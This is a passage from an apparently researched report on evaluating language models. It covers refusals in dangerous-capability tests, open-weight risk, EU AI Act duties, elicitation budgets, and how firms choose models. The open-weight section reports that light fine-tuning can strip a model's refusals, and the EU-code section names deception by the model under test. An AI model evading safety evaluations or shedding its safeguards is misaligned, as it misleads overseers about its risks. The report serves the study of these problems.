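| Checkpoints from before release | Several, to follow the trend during training | A pre-release checkpoint, which went to outside biology testers |
| Helpful-only version | An earlier snapshot, for expert exercises and tests concerning known biological weapons | Scored beside Astra on some biology tests, and given to the outside testers |
| Final model | Mythos 5.1 for tests concerning novel weapons, and for many other tests | Astra, for most published results |
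| Version with product safeguards | Fable 5.1, where the experience of ordinary users matters | Two configurations with safeguards, also tested by the outside biology group |

The helpful-only version matters because a refusal can look like inability. Anthropic found that refusals lowered the final model's scores on several biology tests, so it reported some scores from a helpful-only snapshot instead. Even that snapshot occasionally refused or underperformed. It also came from earlier in training, so it could lack abilities that the model gained later, although Anthropic considers it representative.

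The card is not entirely clear about which version Anthropic used for each test. Anthropic writes in its summary of findings that it ran all the evaluations in that part on the final Mythos snapshot, but its detailed account of the biology tests describes using the earlier one. Someone who read only the summary would misunderstand what some of the scores measure.

Removing refusals doesn't always change the result. OpenAI had set a provisional threshold of 9.40 on one test of biological prediction, where lower scores are better. Astra scored 13.13 and the helpful-only version scored 12.58, so neither came close to the threshold.

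Evaluators can also correct for refusals when they calculate a score. SecureBio, the outside biology group, left out the questions that Astra refused and scored it on the rest. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 of the other 60 right, its corrected score is 60 percent. This avoids counting a refusal as ignorance, but it assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. Those questions may be harder than average, so testing a helpful-only version is better when one is available.

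The companies act before they have proof that a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. It later concluded that Astra had reached that level. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, while acknowledging that it is hard to be sure. Both approaches make sense because a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

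### When the weights are public

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, add safeguards or withdraw it. It loses these options when it publishes the weights. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, no laboratory can enforce a guardrail once people have downloaded the weights. Even mild fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, and people can also fine-tune the model deliberately to remove them.

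Developers of open-weight models have often estimated the risk by measuring how often the model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that refusal rates cover only the released version. In this study for OpenAI, they deliberately adapted the company's gpt-oss model for harm and concluded that it still stayed below OpenAI's "High" risk level and added little to what existing open-weight models could already do. METR (2025) was among the outside groups OpenAI asked to review the method, but it did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

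Wallace and colleagues emphasized the comparison with existing models more than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because a developer can do little after publishing the weights. If an equally capable model is already available, publishing another gives an attacker little new. But this comparison can make a series of releases look safer than it is. If five developers in turn publish models that each score 3 points above the last, every release looks like a small step, yet together they raise the best available score by 15 points. Developers therefore need to report a model's absolute level of ability as well as its difference from existing models.

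### What the European Union's rules cover

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a "general-purpose AI model", roughly what this report calls a foundation model. According to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of European Commission guidance, fine-tuning by the original provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The provider's duties therefore continue through these changes, and it can't treat its chat version as separate from the base model.

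The duties concerning dangerous abilities apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who drafted the accompanying code of practice said they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

The safety chapter of that code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), covers elicitation in an appendix. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods and minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their elicitation must match both what likely misusers could do and how the signatories expect people to use the model. Suitable methods include prompting, tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning and extra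 computing during the test. The required tests therefore cover versions that others could plausibly make from the model, as well as the model as released.

Signing the code is voluntary, and a provider can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall were due to begin on 2 August 2026. On that timetable, the Commission has had these powers for four months as of December 2026. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers both the EU code and a Californian law on frontier AI.

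According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, treats this threshold as a rule of thumb for whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A firm that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its modification.

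Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this limit. Suppose a developer used 10²⁵ operations to train a model with 100 billion parameters, which puts the limit at a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, assuming six operations per parameter per token. That is less than 1/5,000 of the limit. Yet in some experiments, fine-tuning on a hundred examples removed most of a model's refusals. Compute is easy to count but a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's safety, so most of the burden of anticipating dangerous modifications stays with the original provider.

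### When an evaluator can stop

An evaluator making an upper estimate has no natural point at which to stop, because they can always try another prompt, build a better tool or train the model for longer. With enough training, the result would in effect be a different model. Other people will also keep finding new methods. *The Elicitation Game* notes that researchers have sometimes brought out hidden abilities long after a model's release. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* argues that no developer can assemble a test team to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community.

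Evaluators can make the task finite by stating a budget. A developer can claim, for example, that ten engineers with 50,000 GPU-hours and three months could not get the model above a certain score. Another team can check that claim, although the result doesn't show what a larger effort would achieve. Under METR's rule for ending the search within a budget, evaluators fix all the spurious failures they find during tuning, then stop when they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing.

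The evaluators' budget only needs to match that of the people who might cause the harm. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* gives the example of a test team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The team probably has more people and more skill than the terrorists do. Both groups can read newly published methods, so the team can stay ahead if it keeps testing. This argument is weaker for a government or a large criminal group, which may have more resources than the evaluator.

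Evaluators can also narrow the search by comparing the new model with existing tools. If an attacker with the stated budget could get the same help from an already public model, further elicitation of the new model would reveal little about the harm its release would add.

Developers can repeat the first test as tools and training methods improve, to catch what it missed. This works well while the weights stay on the developer's servers, because the developer can respond to a worrying result by tightening safeguards or withdrawing the model. Once the weights are public, retesting can still warn other people what to prepare for, but the developer can no longer take the model back. The developer therefore needs a larger safety margin before releasing the weights than before offering the same model through an interface.

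## How do the priorities of firms choosing a model differ from those of academic evaluators?

A firm building a product on a language model has to pick one complete system, made up of the model, its prompt or fine-tuning, and the software around it. It needs to know whether that system does the job at an acceptable cost, speed and risk. An academic evaluator usually wants to know what caused a difference between two scores, and whether other researchers would find the same difference.

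If system A, with a new prompt, scores five points higher than system B, with an old one, a firm can buy A without knowing how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the prompt. An academic evaluator still has to separate the two effects.

### Four choices that each group makes differently

| Choice | A firm choosing for a product | An academic evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One it can buy and run today, with its own prompt and software | Fixed checkpoints that differ in one known way |
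| Test data | Requests like those of its own users, kept private | Questions that other researchers can also use |
| Metric | Whether the system meets a required standard, along with cost, speed and the harm from errors | A standard score that allows comparison with earlier work |
| Adaptation budget | Whatever each candidate is worth spending on | The same for every model, or fully reported |

Academics who study post-training need open weights, but firms mostly buy closed models. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had deployed AI agents, and 17 used closed models. The other three had specific reasons not to, such as a very large number of requests or rules against sharing sensitive data.

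Closed models can also change after the test. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health advice that models give, covered 41 models from eight developers. Only five of the models were available as dated snapshots, which the developer promises not to change. The researchers had to access the rest through a general name or version number, and developers can update some of those without notice. Academics may therefore be unable to repeat a result, and a firm's product may change after it has passed its tests.

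The two groups differ most clearly in their choice of metric. Lian, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What is the best model?*, propose that users choose the smallest model that reaches the accuracy they need. The team, at the telecoms company China Unicom, wrote 678 questions about practical tasks and tested eight chat models from one family, with 0.5 to 110 billion parameters. They avoided multiple-choice questions because users rarely know the possible answers in advance, and left solved examples out of the prompt because users rarely have any.

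Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 100. Suppose a user needs 80 percent accuracy at both finding logical errors and correcting spelling. If an answer counts as correct when it scores above 60, the model with 7 billion parameters is good enough. If it has to score above 90, the user needs the one with 110 billion. An academic who only wants to know how accuracy changes with size could use either threshold, because the trend was much the same. But a firm would pay for a different model depending on the threshold. The threshold of 90 came closest to human experts' judgments. These models are now old, but the threshold could affect which model a firm needs in any family.

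Firms can also use speed to choose between equally accurate models. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) compares OpenAI Decisions, a specialised service, with GPT-6 Luna, the general model on which it runs. Their quality was equivalent to within one point and both cost about two cents per thousand requests, but the specialised service typically answered in about a fifth of the time. The researchers sent GPT-6 Luna more requests at once, which may have slowed it down, so the real gap could be smaller.

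How much response speed matters depends on the product. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) reports that Rasa, which makes conversational software, saw users become dissatisfied and end conversations early when larger models responded more slowly. But in a survey by Pan and colleagues, 66 percent of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, often because they did background work that would have taken a person much longer.

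Academics try to give every model the same preparation, as in train-before-test, or at least to report what each one received. A firm has no reason to be fair to the models. If one candidate needs two weeks of prompt work and another needs none, the firm can count those two weeks against the first. But it still has reason to adjust the prompt for each serious candidate, since the SAP and Stanford team found that doing so often changed which model came first.

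### How practitioners use benchmarks

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight worked on products or invested in them, and three worked in policy. All three groups used benchmarks to compare models, but they disagreed about whether a better score was enough to act on.

Benchmark scores were often decisive in research. One team leader said that a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People in product and policy were more likely to use a low score to rule a model out than a high score to approve it. A software developer had never seen anyone use a benchmark to decide whether to launch a product, and another interviewee became nervous when colleagues proposed doing so.

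Their caution makes sense, because a benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing that either is good enough. One engineer gave the example of a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70 and 80 percent. A firm might reasonably wait for a model that scores 95 percent, unless human lawyers score only 60 percent on the same questions. Benchmarks were more useful when they measured almost exactly what the user wanted. A developer of speech recognition, for example, could rely on the share of words the system got wrong.

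Some of the interviewees had written their own tests. One company kept its test data private and made sure the suppliers of the models it tested would not keep the data or train on it. Another interviewee tested for safety as defined by company policy, which no public benchmark could do. A third company judged outputs only by hand, because the improvements it wanted were too subtle for automated tests.

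More recent interviews show what product teams do in place of benchmarks. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, a paper at the CHI 2026 conference on human–computer interaction, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) spoke to 19 people who build products on existing language models. Their employers ranged from firms with fewer than five people to large corporations. The researchers identified ten practices:

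| Practice | What it involves | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Informal checks ("vibe checks") | Trying the system and judging whether the outputs seem right | 12 |
| User feedback | Thumbs up or down, interviews, watching people use the product | 17 |
| Expert evaluation | Repeated review by lawyers, clinicians or other specialists | 15 |
| Automated tests | Standard metrics, leaderboards, or another model as judge | 13 |
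| Defining criteria | Turning a word like "appropriate" into something testable | 14 |
| Choosing metrics | Picking a few that the team can understand and act on | 14 |
| Building reusable tools | Replacing one-off tests with a standard process | 11 |
| Agreeing on aims | Meetings to settle what the team is evaluating | 13 |
| Documentation | Recording definitions, prompts and correct answers | 6 |
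| Advocacy | Persuading the organisation to pay for evaluation | 10 |

Some informal checks were systematic. A designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, checked whether each reply sounded like that character, and recorded scores out of ten in a spreadsheet. Some teams used leaderboards to narrow their search for a model, but none reported running a large benchmark suite such as MMLU on its product.

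Participants found it easier to collect results than to use them. Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning an evaluation into an improvement, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the model or the retrieval step, which finds documents for the model to consult. One team accepted a tester's criticism that its chatbot was patronising, but didn't know whether to change the tone of the prompt, the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation. Another participant asked colleagues what they would do if only half of the product's answers were supported by its sources, and nobody had a plan.

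Large companies have similar problems. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and then surveyed its developers. About half of the respondents had used a language model to judge outputs, and nearly all of those found it at least somewhat useful. Yet 66 percent of respondents said such evaluations were unreliable and often needed repeating. About 37 percent had run A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to different users at the same time, and all of them found the tests useful. Every team interviewed released new features to a small group first.

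Van der Maden and colleagues cite this study as showing that Microsoft's teams spend 76.6 percent of their effort on manual testing. But in the study, 76.6 percent is the share of survey respondents who mentioned spending some amount of manual effort.

The percentages are rough. Nahar and colleagues emailed 12,878 people and received 332 responses, of which only 182 concerned language models. People who struggle with evaluation may have been more likely to reply. For both sets of 19 interviews, the researchers recruited partly through professional networks, and all three studies depend on what people said they did. But the researchers recruited from quite different places and heard much the same thing, which is good evidence that these problems are common, though it doesn't show how common they are.

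The studies are also getting old. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) notes that earlier interview studies of AI-based software predate the shift to agents. Pan and colleagues studied agents between April and November 2025 and found a similar reliance on people. Human evaluation was the main method for 74 percent, and 75 percent of teams used no formal benchmarks. However, 68 percent of those agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Teams whose agents now work much longer may have had to automate more of their testing.

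### The Llama 4 ranking

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena (now called Arena), converts the votes into ratings. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1417. The launch announcement, quoted on the programmer Willison's blog, attributed this rating to "an experimental chat version".

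That version ranked second. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), it dropped to fifth when LMArena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers. The version Meta had released ranked 32nd on 12 April. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which it tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was a customized model.

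The second-place ranking was a real result for the customized version, and it showed that Meta could adapt Llama 4 to please voters. But a firm choosing a model could not use the ranking, because Meta had released a different version. An academic studying the released weights could not use it either, because nobody outside Meta could tell how much of the rating came from the customization.

A fall of 30 places also exaggerates the difference in ability. The Decoder notes that neighbouring models often have very close ratings, so a modest drop in rating can move a model down many places. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, a page that combines results from many benchmarks, ranks the released version 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time.

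Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. A table of such scores would not describe any single model that someone could use.

Developers can also gain an advantage by testing many versions privately and publishing only the best rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before the release of Llama 4. Suppose, for illustration, that all 27 were equally good and that chance typically moved each rating by 10 points. The highest rating would then be about 20 points too high, on average.

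Several of that paper's authors work for Cohere, whose own models compete in the ranking. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer may submit as many variants as LMArena has capacity for, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. That answers the charge of secrecy, but the policy still favours companies that can afford to build many variants.

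Arena's rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, are now stricter. A developer who wants a score listed before the full release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if that confirmation turns out to be false. Developers may still test several variants privately, but Arena treats a pre-release score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. New votes remove the part of the score that came from luck, but not the advantage of having picked the variant that voters like best, which may not be the one that works best in a firm's product.

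The system prompt also matters. The April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose a system prompt for their public models. The current version no longer mentions this option.

### Fine-tuning a small model or prompting a large one

Firms often have to choose between paying once to fine-tune a small model and paying more for every call to a large one. Let F be the cost of fine-tuning, s the cost of each call to the small model and l the cost of each call to the large one. After N calls, the small model has cost F + Ns and the large one Nl. If their quality is equal, the two totals match when:

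N = F / (l − s)

In a hypothetical example, a firm pays $12,000 to label data, fine-tune a small model and test it. Each call then costs $0.002, compared with $0.010 for the large model. At a saving of $0.008 per call, the firm breaks even after 1.5 million calls, or 300 days at 5,000 calls a day. If the large model's supplier halves its price to $0.005 before the firm starts, the break-even point rises to 4 million calls.

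Different models could plausibly be equal in quality on narrow tasks. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) finds that medium and large models performed almost equally well after fine-tuning on enough task data. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, without any fine-tuning, did about as well as the best fine-tuned models. But reasoning models sometimes needed several hundred times as many tokens as other models, which would make l much larger.

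When quality differs, the firm also has to count the cost of errors. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, do this by putting a price on each error, which is the most that the firm would pay to avoid it. They price delays and unanswered questions in the same way. Let p be the price of an error, and let e_s and e_l be the error rates of the small and large models. The break-even point becomes:

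N = F / [(l − s) − p(e_s − e_l)]

Suppose an error costs the firm $1, and the small model is wrong 3.0 percent of the time and the large one 2.8 percent. The extra errors cost $0.002 per call, so the saving falls from $0.008 to $0.006 and the firm breaks even after 2 million calls. If the small model were wrong 3.6 percent of the time, the extra errors would cancel the saving and the firm would never break even.

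A firm may be unable to measure such small differences. With 500 test questions and an error rate near 3 percent, chance typically moves the measured rate by about 0.8 points. At $1 per error, that shifts the estimated cost of errors by $0.008 per call, as much as the entire saving. To choose between the models on this basis, the firm would need several thousand questions, or errors that cost it much less.

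The price of an error is also hard to estimate. In their example of medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson assume that a malpractice suit costs $500,000 and that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a suit, which gives a price of about $333 per error. This covers only what the doctor or hospital pays in lawsuits. Most patients harmed by an error never sue, so a hospital that used this figure would leave most of the harm out of its decision.

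Changes by the supplier add a further cost. One manager at Microsoft told Nahar and colleagues that after changing the model or the prompt, "you have to go through everything again". About 40 percent of survey respondents reported problems with evaluating a product after such a move. If the firm expects to spend R_l on retesting the large model, and R_s on retesting or retraining the small one, the formula becomes:

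N = (F + R_s − R_l) / [(l − s) − p(e_s − e_l)]

Continuing the invented example, suppose the supplier changes the large model twice and each retest costs $1,500. The small model needs no retest if the firm runs it on its own computers and leaves it unchanged. If it instead rents the small model from a supplier that withdraws it, the firm might have to pay $6,000 to fine-tune a replacement:

| Invented case | Extra fixed cost of the small model | Saving per call | Break-even |
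|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | $12,000 | $0.008 | 1.5 million calls |
| Small model makes 0.2 points more errors | $12,000 | $0.006 | 2.0 million calls |
| The same, with two retests of the large model | $9,000 | $0.006 | 1.5 million calls |
| The same, with a replacement for the small model | $15,000 | $0.006 | 2.5 million calls |

Most teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues did not make this calculation, because their agents saved the time of expensive people such as doctors and senior engineers, and the cost of running even the best model was negligible in comparison. Zellinger and Thomson likewise recommend the most powerful available model for most meaningful work, because errors usually cost more than model calls. Of the teams in Pan and colleagues' study, 70 percent relied on prompting existing models without changing their weights. One team that did fine-tune had a very large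 number of requests and already owned the GPUs.

Teams also preferred prompting because it made moving to a newer model easier. But a newer model could break an agent whose prompts and software fitted the old one, so one team kept old models running beside the new ones. The team could not have predicted this problem from a higher benchmark score for the new model.

### Where each group needs the other's work

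Firms can use public benchmarks to make a shortlist. The benchmarks cost almost nothing, and a model that does very badly on a related test is unlikely to be the best choice. But the firm should set a lenient cutoff, because a low score can come from the way the test marks answers. The Decoder reports that Llama 4 Scout's score on the testing company Artificial Analysis's overall index rose from 36 to 43 when the company began to accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A".

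To choose from the shortlist, the firm needs a private test built from its own work. It can collect real requests, have people who know the subject write or check the answers, and set some of the questions aside until the prompts are final. It should run each complete system on the questions and record cost and delay as well as errors. Keeping the questions private reduces the chance that a developer has trained on them. Lian and colleagues wrote their benchmark's questions from scratch to avoid leaks but then published them, so later models may have been trained on them.

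A private test has the opposite weakness, since nobody outside the firm can check it. That does little harm if the firm uses the result only to choose a supplier. If it advertises the result, readers can't tell whether the questions favoured its product or whether the firm tried 27 versions first. A firm could reduce this problem by publishing its old questions when it replaces them.

Firms need the methods of controlled research when a product fails and they want to know why. Van der Maden and colleagues advise teams to change one thing at a time and record the effect, which is how an academic would isolate a cause. Suppose an invented support assistant gets 30 of 100 questions wrong. The team could proceed like this:

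1. It runs the 30 questions again with nothing changed. Four are now right, so chance decides some of the results.
2. For the other 26, it gives the model the correct document by hand. Fifteen are now right, which points to retrieval.
3. For the remaining 11, it keeps the correct document and rewrites the prompt. Five are now right.
4. For the last six, it keeps both changes and tries a stronger model. Four are now right, and the team checks whether its own answers to the other two are wrong.

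The team should work on retrieval first. If it had relied on a leaderboard, it would have been more likely to buy the stronger model, which was clearly needed for only four of the questions. That count depends on the order of the steps, however, because a stronger model might have answered some questions correctly even with the wrong documents. The team also has to run the final system on all 100 questions, since a change that corrects some answers can make others wrong.

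Few firms can afford to run such experiments on the models themselves, so they rely on published research to learn which risks to test for. Researchers depend on firms to learn what people ask models to do and which mistakes matter. Privacy rules limit how much firms can share, and at Microsoft those rules often prevented even the product's developers from reading customers' conversations.
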